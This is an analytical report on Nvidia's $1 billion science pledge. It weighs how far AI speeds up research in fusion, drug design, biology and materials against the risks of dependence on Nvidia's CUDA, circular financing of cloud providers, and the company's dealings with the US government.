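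About 20 computers could have finished HEAT-ML's training simulations in a day, and the TCV model was trained on a small set of experiments, so neither project shows that fusion researchers need much more computing than they have. Larger simulations of turbulence in the plasma need far more computing, and training an AI model to approximate them would be a better use of Nvidia's support.

Gil has also cited AI simulations of the electricity grid that run 1,000 times faster, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, a page of news summaries. Such simulations could help planners compare many more ways of connecting a new power station, though they would still have to get permits and build the lines.

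### Medicine: choosing which molecules to test

A drug usually works by attaching to a particular protein in the body. There are far more possible molecules than any laboratory could make, but an AI model can propose candidates and rank them by how well they are likely to attach to the protein. The laboratory then makes only the highest-ranked ones.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026, describes a test of this approach in which two versions of Claude, the company's AI model, designed new proteins to bind to 15 targets. They succeeded against 14, and between 22% and 35% of the designs bound. Anthropic says this task has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

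Binding is an early step in making a drug. A protein can bind tightly to its target and still be toxic, break down too quickly, or have no effect on the disease. Anthropic also has an interest in good results because it sells the model it was testing, though binding can be measured fairly objectively.

Another system, Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed an existing drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Human researchers tested the drug on retinal cells in a dish, not on patients. It helped the cells clear away debris, which may protect them. Blekhman says in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and a similar Google system did in hours what would typically take a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. He doubts that this will make science as a whole faster for now.

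Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. The company had a drug candidate by early 2021, about 18 months after choosing the target, and published the results of a mid-stage trial in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

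The trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, and was designed mainly to test safety. A larger trial would be needed to show that rentosertib works. Even if AI had designed the drug in a day, the company would have reached the same point only about 18 months sooner, because testing would still have taken four years.

### The virtual cell

Biologists also want to predict what a drug does inside a cell after it reaches its target. The $1.8 billion virtual biology initiative, which its partners expanded the day before the October summit, aims to provide the data for this. According to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026), the partners want to train models that predict how cells respond to interventions such as drugs or gene changes.

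Most existing data come from cells that scientists haven't altered, which makes it hard to tell causes from effects. If a gene is unusually active in diseased cells, its activity may be causing the disease or may be a response to it. Scientists can find out by turning the gene off in some cells and comparing them with untreated ones. Doing this for every gene takes many experiments, because a human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and turning one off may affect a liver cell and a neuron differently. Testing every pair of genes would involve about 200 million combinations.

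A model that had learned from some of these experiments could predict the rest, and biologists would then test only the most interesting predictions. But when researchers in Heidelberg compared seven deep-learning models with very simple methods in 2025, none of the models was better at predicting the effects of altering genes. One of the simple methods predicted the effect of altering two genes by adding up the effects of altering each one separately. Newer models may have improved, but the result suggests that a larger model won't necessarily predict better.

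Biohub, the nonprofit that leads the initiative, is putting most of its own money into measurement, with $400 million of its $500 million going to new technologies. These include a type of electron microscopy that shows near-atomic detail inside cells, light microscopes that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue, and tools for altering cells and whole organisms. The Department of Energy will contribute supercomputing, X-ray facilities and automated laboratories. NIH (2026) wants the models to predict how cells respond to disease.

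Nvidia will support Biohub's AI biology initiative with computing, software and technical expertise, and it has described its $1 billion pledge in similar terms. It has not said whether this support counts towards the $1 billion. The computing will become more useful as the data arrive, but most scientists will have to wait for some of them. *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026) reports that commercial funders get a year of exclusive access before Biohub makes the datasets public.

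### Materials: choosing the next experiment

In materials research, an AI system can choose experiments as well as predict their results. Suppose a chemist wants to mix eight metals into a better catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. Even if each metal's share changes only in steps of 10%, there are more than 19,000 possible mixtures. The system starts with a few tests and fits a model that predicts how well each untested mixture will perform and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then chooses mixtures that look promising or would improve the model's predictions a lot, and updates the model after each round of tests.

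A team at MIT published a system of this kind, CRESt, in 2025. The team used it to search for a catalyst for a fuel cell that runs on formate, a simple salt. CRESt also used scientific papers to narrow the search before the experiments began. Robots mixed the ingredients, made the samples and tested them, while the system used cameras to check for problems. Over three months the team explored more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran about 3,500 electrochemical tests.

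The best catalyst contained eight elements and produced 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The team confirmed the result in a working fuel cell, which is stronger evidence than a prediction that a material would be stable. The team did not run a parallel search without AI, so it is hard to say how much time the system saved, since robots alone would have sped up the tests. A commercial fuel cell would also need a catalyst that lasts for years and that a factory can make cheaply.

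### A bottleneck calculation

The time that faster computing saves depends on how much of a project is computing. The same rule limits the speedup of a program when only part of it runs on a GPU. Suppose a project lasts 100 weeks, with 20 weeks of computing, 60 weeks of experiments and 20 weeks of other work, such as planning and writing. If computing becomes ten times faster, it takes 2 weeks, and the whole project takes 82 weeks. With infinitely fast computers, the project would still take 80 weeks.

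| Change to the project | Computing | Experiments | Other work | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Computing ten times faster | 2 | 60 | 20 | 82 |
| Computing takes no time | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Computing ten times faster, half as many experiments | 2 | 30 | 20 | 52 |
| Computing ten times faster, a tenth as many experiments | 2 | 6 | 20 | 28 |

The last two rows show why better predictions matter more than faster ones. If the team uses its extra computing to rule out half the experiments in advance, it finishes in about half the time. But the predictions have to be good enough to trust, because the team may find nothing if they rule out the one material that would have worked.

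The calculation assumes that the tasks happen one after another. A team that runs its simulations while its experiments are in progress might save no time with faster computers. A project that is 90% computing would take 19% as long with computers ten times as fast. Some research in astrophysics, climate science and fusion is close to 90% computing.

Buck's example of materials work that went from weeks to days has the same limitation. If those weeks were one step in a two-year project, the speedup would shorten the project only slightly.

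### Where scientists say the delays are

Scientists report that AI already saves them time, and that many of their delays have moved to later stages of research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of 637 US and UK scientists with data on 15 million uses of Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research.

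About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. If a laboratory can test five hypotheses a month and AI raises its supply of good ones from six a month to twelve, the backlog grows by seven a month instead of one. The laboratory would not make more discoveries unless the AI also helped it choose better hypotheses to test.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Someone who saved seven hours would then have less than five and a quarter left.

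Hall points out that the researchers recruited scientists for the survey through online panels, which may have too many frequent AI users. The scientists also estimated for themselves how much time they had saved, and people often misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken. The backlog of hypotheses would also be less of a loss if the ideas were poor. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu said the study did not look at their quality, but he suspected that most were plausible enough to be worth testing.

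Two other AI companies have published studies of how scientists use their products. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because they could finish tasks faster. They had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so few sceptics are likely to have taken part.

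Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. The company also modelled how much AI could increase scientific output, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the main results. If current AI were widely used, output would grow by a factor of 1.96 in computing and 1.41 in chemistry. If AI could do everything except physical work, output would grow by a factor of 15 to 16 in some computational fields but only three to four in biology, chemistry and materials science, where scientists spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks.

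These results come from a model rather than from observed gains. Radar Digital notes that the model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses. Under the simple bottleneck rule, a field where 40% of the work is physical could speed up by at most 2.5 times, somewhat below Anthropic's estimate. Both approaches imply that chemists will gain much less than mathematicians until laboratories can do physical work faster.

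All three studies come from companies that sell AI and have a commercial interest in showing that it helps scientists, so their evidence of bottlenecks is more credible than their evidence of benefits. The studies also measure the use of AI tools, and a scientist who uses a chatbot to write code may not need the GPUs that Nvidia could provide.

### More papers on fewer topics

Studies of published papers cover a much longer period than surveys. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and checked its accuracy against experts’ judgments. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

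Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Ambitious scientists and well-funded groups may be more likely to adopt AI, so these differences do not prove that AI caused them. The gap remained among scientists with similar early careers, which rules out only part of this explanation.

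To measure how broad the research was, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared equal-sized samples of papers that did and didn't use AI. The AI papers' spread was 4.63% smaller. Follow-up work also showed 22% less engagement between scientists. They found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity or funding priority made little difference.

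This is some evidence for Messeri and Crockett's warning that methods suited to AI could crowd out others. But the narrowing is small, and most of the papers used older methods such as image-recognition networks rather than today's language models and agents. Early evidence on language models also suggests some narrowing, but Hao and colleagues call it preliminary. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most scientists said AI had broadened research agendas in their field, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work, according to Gamble.

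Nvidia could reduce this effect through its choice of recipients. If it favours groups that can use GPUs immediately, it will mostly support fields that already have large datasets.

### How short of computing universities are

More computing helps most where scientists now have too little. In 2024, a team led by Brown University researchers surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing available to them for AI research. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower. Only 10% had access to Nvidia's H100s, then among its most powerful GPUs. The sample was small and consisted of AI researchers, who need more GPUs than most scientists.

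A federal task force estimated the national need in January 2023, when it proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource. That is about $430 million a year, more than twice the yearly value of Nvidia's pledge if the company spreads it evenly. The resource has so far depended heavily on donated computing, including an earlier $30 million contribution from Nvidia. Figures comparing researchers' requests with the supply are hard to find, so it is unclear how many good projects the resource has to turn away.

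Codreanu also accepts that computing limits some scientists. He told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can test their hypotheses entirely on computers, but that access to computing, the cost of large simulations, and a lack of good data and benchmarks hold them back.

In 2015 Amy Apon of Clemson University and colleagues compared the research output of US universities with and without their own high-performance computers. After allowing for the universities' other resources, they found that having such a machine made research more productive in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and evolutionary biology, but not in computer science, economics or English. The study measured academic output, not useful inventions, and today's computer scientists need far more computing than those of 2015. It is still some of the most direct evidence that computing on campus can increase research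 in fields that use a lot of simulation.

Some important results have needed less computing than people might expect. Google DeepMind's final training of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 11 days on 128 processor cores designed for AI. A well-equipped university could have managed that run, though developing the model took many more experiments.

### Automated laboratories and AI agents

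Supporters of the Genesis Mission reply that AI will soon remove the later bottlenecks too. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that teams of AI agents can speed up several stages of research at once, including reading papers, writing analysis code and running simulations. Even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, agents can compare earlier results with many hypotheses and help scientists design a more informative experiment next. In the bottleneck calculation, that would reduce the number of experiments rather than the time each one takes.

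The SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee's *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs*, which a group of outside advisers presented to the Department of Energy in July 2026, sets targets for this:

| Field | Target | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | Ten times fewer experiments, with 75% of routine experimental cycles running autonomously | Within five years |
| Fusion | Development 10 to 100 times faster, leading to a first US pilot plant | 2035 |
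| Biology | Crops, medicines and materials that scientists design on a computer and make successfully at the first attempt | 2035 |

The magnet programme shows how the approach would work. The strongest permanent magnets contain rare earths, and the US depends on China at every stage of their supply. The advisers want AI models to search for magnets that need less of the scarcest elements or tolerate impurities from US ores. The search would also account for cost, to avoid spending months on a magnet too expensive to make. If the tenfold reduction in experiments applied to the 100-week project, it would take 46 weeks, or 28 if computing also became ten times faster.

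These figures are goals, and the roadmap does not show that anyone has reached them. Its vice chair works for Google DeepMind, and the fusion group included an AMD executive, so some of the advisers come from companies that would benefit. The advisers also concede that AI "will not eliminate the need for experiments, facilities, or human creativity".

The fusion target seems the hardest to meet. A surrogate can cut a calculation from half an hour to a few milliseconds, as HEAT-ML did, but a pilot plant also needs materials that survive years of radiation and a way to produce its own tritium fuel. AI can speed up testing by giving engineers a short list of wall materials, but they still need to expose those materials to radiation and see how they age. Planning permission and construction would take years even with a perfect design.

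Nvidia's main software contribution is Nemotron for Science, a free package it released in November. Nvidia says the package's chemistry dataset contains nearly 50,000 questions for training and testing models on properties such as how well a molecule dissolves and how the human body processes it. Many drug candidates fail because of such properties, so a model that predicted them well could spare a laboratory some failed experiments. Companies including Lila Sciences and Terray Therapeutics are using or adapting the underlying model to plan experiments, extract knowledge from chemistry data and design treatments.

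A high score on these questions would show that a model can predict known results. To show that the model speeds up research, someone would have to compare laboratories that use it with similar ones that don't, and measure how long each takes to find a useful molecule. The package is less than a month old, so it is too early for such a comparison.

Physical automation is further behind. Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many groups. Clinical trials are slower still, because doctors have to find patients and wait to see whether the patients improve. A robot can't shorten a two-year wait to learn whether a drug prevents a relapse, although a better measurement might reveal the answer sooner.

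Automated laboratories can mix and heat materials quickly, but their results may also need a slower review by experts. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley Lab, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none was new. They thought the automated analysis had mistaken known materials for the ordered structures a computer had predicted.

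Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why AI's much faster progress in mathematics will not simply carry over to biology. A computer can often check a mathematical answer at almost no cost, so an AI system can try huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but Zitnik describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to better hypothesis as still often anecdotal.

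Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Nvidia's engineers could help a university connect AI models to its laboratory equipment, and Nvidia's GPUs could analyse the results, but the university would probably need other funding for robots, chemicals and technicians.

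## Dependence on one supplier

A university that receives GPUs or engineers under the pledge may keep buying from Nvidia afterwards, whether or not its research speeds up. Economists use the term "lock-in" when a customer stays with a supplier because switching costs too much, even if a rival offers a better deal. Lilly says the pledge involves Nvidia "embedding its hardware and software" across top national laboratories.

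### How lock-in would arise

Suppose a research group gets free time on Nvidia GPUs. A doctoral student writes the group's simulation in CUDA because the GPUs are available and Nvidia's libraries already contain most of the routines she needs. Over the next few years the group extends the program, tunes it to the way Nvidia's chips read memory and checks its results against experiments. New students learn CUDA from older ones. When the free time ends, the group applies for a grant to buy its own computer, but its simulation runs only on Nvidia's chips.

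Whether the group is stuck depends on how much it plans to spend. If *P* is the price of the Nvidia equipment it would otherwise buy, *d* is the discount a rival offers and *C* is the one-off cost of moving the program, switching saves money only when

*d* × *P* > *C*

Lock-in is a bigger problem for small university groups than for the national laboratories. If moving the program takes a programmer six months and costs $100,000, and the rival is 20% cheaper, switching saves money only on purchases above $500,000. A department that needs $200,000 of servers would save $40,000 on them, less than the cost of the conversion, so it stays with Nvidia. A national laboratory spending $200 million would save $40 million, enough to convert 400 such programs. A Phase I team has only nine months, so it could not spend six of them on the conversion, whatever the discount.

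CUDA's licence also bars users from reverse-engineering CUDA-compiled programs to translate them for another maker's chips. A group can still rewrite its own source code, so the restriction mainly affects those that rely on someone else's compiled software.

AI researchers depend less on Nvidia than people who write simulations do. Many of them use PyTorch, a free framework that runs on AMD's GPUs and Google's AI chips as well as Nvidia's. A model written entirely in PyTorch may need few changes to run on another company's chips. Switching is harder when a group has added its own CUDA routines for speed or built on one of Nvidia's specialised scientific packages.

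### What it costs to move a program

AMD's equivalent of CUDA is ROCm. Its programming language, HIP, copies most of CUDA's functions under new names, so a tool can convert much of a CUDA program by replacing the names. AMD reported that when it converted Caffe, an early deep-learning program of about 55,000 lines, 99.6% of the code either needed no change or was converted automatically. One developer finished the rest in less than a week.

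AMD chose that example, and a converted program may work but still run slowly. Nvidia's GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs have used groups of 64. Code that assumes 32 can leave half of an AMD group idle or give wrong answers until a programmer finds and removes the assumption.

The best measurement from a laboratory code comes from Argonne. CRK-HACC simulates how matter and gas formed the large structures of the universe, and its developers originally wrote its GPU routines in CUDA. Rangel, Pennycook and colleagues (2023) converted them to SYCL, an open programming standard, and ran the result on AMD, Intel and Nvidia GPUs. They scored it with an average that gives extra weight to the worst result. A score of 1 means that the code matches the best known version on every chip. CRK-HACC scored 0.96, a loss of about 4%, with some tuning for particular chips but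 almost no separate code for each maker. Several members of the team worked for Intel, SYCL's main backer.

WarpX, a program for simulating particle accelerators, is another example. In 2022 it ran on Oak Ridge's AMD-based Frontier, on the Nvidia-based Summit and Perlmutter, and on Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Its developers, many at Berkeley Lab, used a portable library similar to Kokkos and RAJA.

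Public money paid for much of this portability. The Department of Energy spent about $1.8 billion on its Exascale Computing Project, which prepared scientific programs and shared software for the first exascale machines. Those machines used AMD and Intel GPUs, so teams had to port their CUDA programs. The project also paid for new scientific features, so only part of the $1.8 billion went toward changing suppliers. A university group can use the resulting libraries for free, but it still needs someone to rewrite its program to use them.

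Moving a program from one maker's GPUs to another's is usually easier than moving it to GPUs in the first place. Most of the effort in Oak Ridge's early conversions went into reorganising the code, and a program keeps its new structure when it moves to another maker's GPU. AI coding tools should reduce the work further, because a programmer can check a translated routine by comparing its output with the original's. If Nvidia's engineers help scientists write programs with portable libraries from the start, the pledge could reduce dependence on Nvidia, though the company has little commercial reason to encourage that.

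### Nvidia's share of the chips

Estimates of Nvidia's market share depend on which chips are counted. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the rest came from chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Universities can rent these chips but generally can't install them on campus. Among data-centre GPUs that anyone can buy, analysts usually put Nvidia's share at 80% or more.

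The national laboratories look very different. The table shows the number of GPUs in seven of their large machines: Frontier, El Capitan, Lux, Aurora, Perlmutter, Polaris and Venado. It then adds the two biggest Nvidia systems planned for Argonne.

| GPU maker | GPUs in the seven machines | Share | With Equinox and Solstice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 92,000 | 55% | 92,000 | 33% |
| Intel | 64,000 | 38% | 64,000 | 23% |
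| Nvidia | 11,000 | 7% | 121,000 | 44% |

These shares are rough, because one GPU can be several times as fast as another. The count also omits planned machines with no published number of GPUs, including AMD's Discovery at Oak Ridge and Nvidia's Mission, Vision and Doudna. Still, the laboratories have bought so many AMD and Intel chips that they can hardly be dependent on Nvidia. Solstice alone would move Nvidia from a distant third to first, although companies will use some of that machine.

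AMD also stresses that its GPUs directly support 64-bit arithmetic, which many simulations need for accuracy. The AMD chip in Lux peaks at about 79 teraflops in that arithmetic, roughly twice the peak of Nvidia's B200. A laboratory that mainly runs simulations may therefore prefer AMD even if Nvidia offers a discount, while one that mainly trains AI models has less reason to do so.

AMD's $500 million pledge to the Genesis Mission, which Wilkinson reported alongside Nvidia's, could give universities a second supplier. Students who work on donated AMD machines will learn ROCm, AMD's software platform, and their groups will have a reason to keep their programs portable. But a group that receives only AMD equipment could become similarly dependent on AMD. AMD promises "open software ecosystems". Most of ROCm is open source, so other companies can inspect and adapt it, but its fastest routines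 are tuned for AMD's chips.

### Cloud providers and circular financing

The pledge's third use, support for cloud providers that serve government needs, could affect dependence on Nvidia even if scientists write no CUDA code, because the provider chooses the chips when an agency rents computing. Global Biz Outlook's *NVIDIA and Partners Unveil America's AI Infrastructure Blueprint* lists one likely candidate for support, CoreWeave Federal, which plans to offer the US government a secure cloud running on Nvidia GPUs. Its competitors include AWS, which plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US agencies and offers its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's.

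Some scientists would hardly notice which chips their provider used. A biologist who pays by the token for an open model just sends and receives text, and can often switch to another host of the same model in an afternoon. Switching chips is much harder for the provider, because it has invested in the GPUs.

Nvidia has unusually close financial ties to some of these providers. Critics call part of this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. According to CoreWeave (2026), Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each in January 2026. CoreWeave planned to build more than 5 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030 and to adopt several generations of Nvidia's equipment, including its Rubin GPUs and Vera processors.

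At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would recover its $2 billion investment as gross profit once CoreWeave had bought about $2.7 billion of Nvidia hardware, and it would still own the shares. The companies did not say that CoreWeave had to spend the investment on chips, and they planned to use Nvidia's financial strength to obtain land, power and buildings sooner. This makes little practical difference, because using Nvidia's money for land leaves CoreWeave more of its own to spend on GPUs.

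Share purchases are the smaller part of Nvidia's support. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives figures from an investigation by the technology news site The Information. By its July quarter, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default. It had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud companies. Parekh explains that lenders typically won't finance the full cost of a GPU purchase, and Nvidia's equity helps to cover the gap. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank. (Neoclouds are the newer cloud firms that specialise in AI.)

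*Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) reported that Nvidia owned about 10% of CoreWeave by November. Some investors and analysts worry that trouble at one company could spread to the others. Nvidia's sales might also look healthier than they are if its own money creates part of the demand. Nvidia says the demand is real, and the headline of *Huang* (Dina, 2026) quotes Huang as calling it "off the charts". If he is right, Nvidia's money mostly gets data centres built sooner. Colette Kress, interim chief executive in November, said the company was proud to support the industry and would stay disciplined about new deals.

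AMD has made a similar arrangement, but with its own shares. In 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of them as OpenAI bought AMD GPUs and met other targets. A laboratory that bought from AMD would still be buying from a supplier that uses this kind of financing.

The practical danger for scientists is that a provider fails while they still need it. Parekh reports that in October, shares in CoreWeave and two similar companies fell by 15% to 20% in a week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default. If a provider went bankrupt, a research group might lose its unused credits and would have to move its data quickly.

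No Nvidia investment in a cloud company is known to count towards the $1 billion. The CoreWeave purchase cannot be part of the pledge, since it was twice as large and Nvidia made it more than eight months before the announcement. Constantin wrote that the pledge would "back" cloud providers, which could include buying shares in them in future, but Nvidia's December description of the pledge makes that less likely.

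### Nvidia's other business with the government

The US government runs the Genesis Mission and also decides where Nvidia may sell its best chips. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Commerce Department issues the export licences. These decisions can involve far more money than Nvidia's $1 billion pledge. When the government began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need.

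On December 8, 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) reports that Trump had first asked for 50%. It also reports that Huang testified under oath that the White House asked Nvidia in October 2025 for $25 million towards Trump's new ballroom. Nvidia paid and asked not to be named.

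Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the testimony public, according to The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump, JD Vance dragged into Jensen Huang's Nvidia 'Spygate' controversy* (2026) reports that Democrats are now questioning both the donation and the chip approvals. The order of events gives them a reason to ask, but it does not show that the donation bought the approval. None of these three reports links the donation or the approval to the science pledge, which Nvidia announced ten months after the H200 decision.

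Nvidia also has an interest in how the government enforces its export rules. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was helping to move Nvidia chips to China. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

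The dispute is about how the case moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025 and told them that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The investigators declined to meet the lawyer, and a Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler instructed them to handle the case according to the rules. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) notes that most of the account comes from unnamed officials and that no charges were public by December 1.

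Huang resigned on November 12 after admitting a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but he has since returned as chief executive. In Nvidia's announcement that day, the board's chair said he expected customer commitments to continue without interruption. Nvidia restated the science pledge on December 2, so Huang's resignation does not seem to have ended it.

Nvidia could gain influence without a secret bargain, because officials who rely on it to make a presidential programme succeed might hesitate to make decisions that hurt the company. But the evidence since October points the other way. The administration announced tougher controls on AI chip exports in November, little more than a month after the pledge.

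### Rules on gifts and purchases

No single law governs a company's contribution to US science. The rules depend on who receives it:

| Recipient | Main rules |
|---|---|
| A federal official | Federal ethics rules on personal gifts |
| The Department of Energy | Laws that let the department accept gifts, and limits on unpaid services |
| A national laboratory | Its contract with the department, and the law on cooperative research |
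| A university | Its own gift policy, plus federal grant rules if the gift supports a funded project |

Federal ethics rules generally bar officials from accepting personal gifts from a company that does business with their agency or wants a decision from it, with small exceptions such as items worth $20 or less. Most laboratory staff work for contractors and follow their employer's rules instead. Neither set of rules stops an institution from accepting a supercomputer as a gift.

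An agency normally needs permission from Congress to keep a gift, so that officials can't use private money to spend more than Congress has approved. Congress has given the energy secretary that permission for gifts that support the department's work. Another law restricts unpaid work for the government, which could affect Nvidia's engineers. Agencies can usually accept such work if the people doing it agree in writing not to claim payment.

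Laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. Both sides may provide staff and equipment, but only the company may provide money. The partners can keep some results confidential for up to five years, so results from publicly supported work on Nvidia's machines might not be released immediately.

Federal grant rules also limit how a university can value a company's contribution when counting it toward the university's required share of a project's cost. The university can't value donated equipment above its market price at the time of the gift, so an old GPU could not count at its original price. It must value a company engineer's time at their normal pay plus benefits and overheads. Nvidia does not have to follow these rules when it adds up its $1 billion.

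Purchasing rules offer the most direct protection against lock-in. Federal agencies must normally hold an open competition, and the department expects its laboratories to seek competing bids. Universities spending federal grants generally can't demand a particular brand if an equivalent product would do, and a company that writes the specification for a purchase can't bid on it. But these rules apply once a buyer has decided what it needs. If a laboratory can show that a new machine must run its existing CUDA programs without months of conversion, it can require that, and AMD would have little chance of winning.
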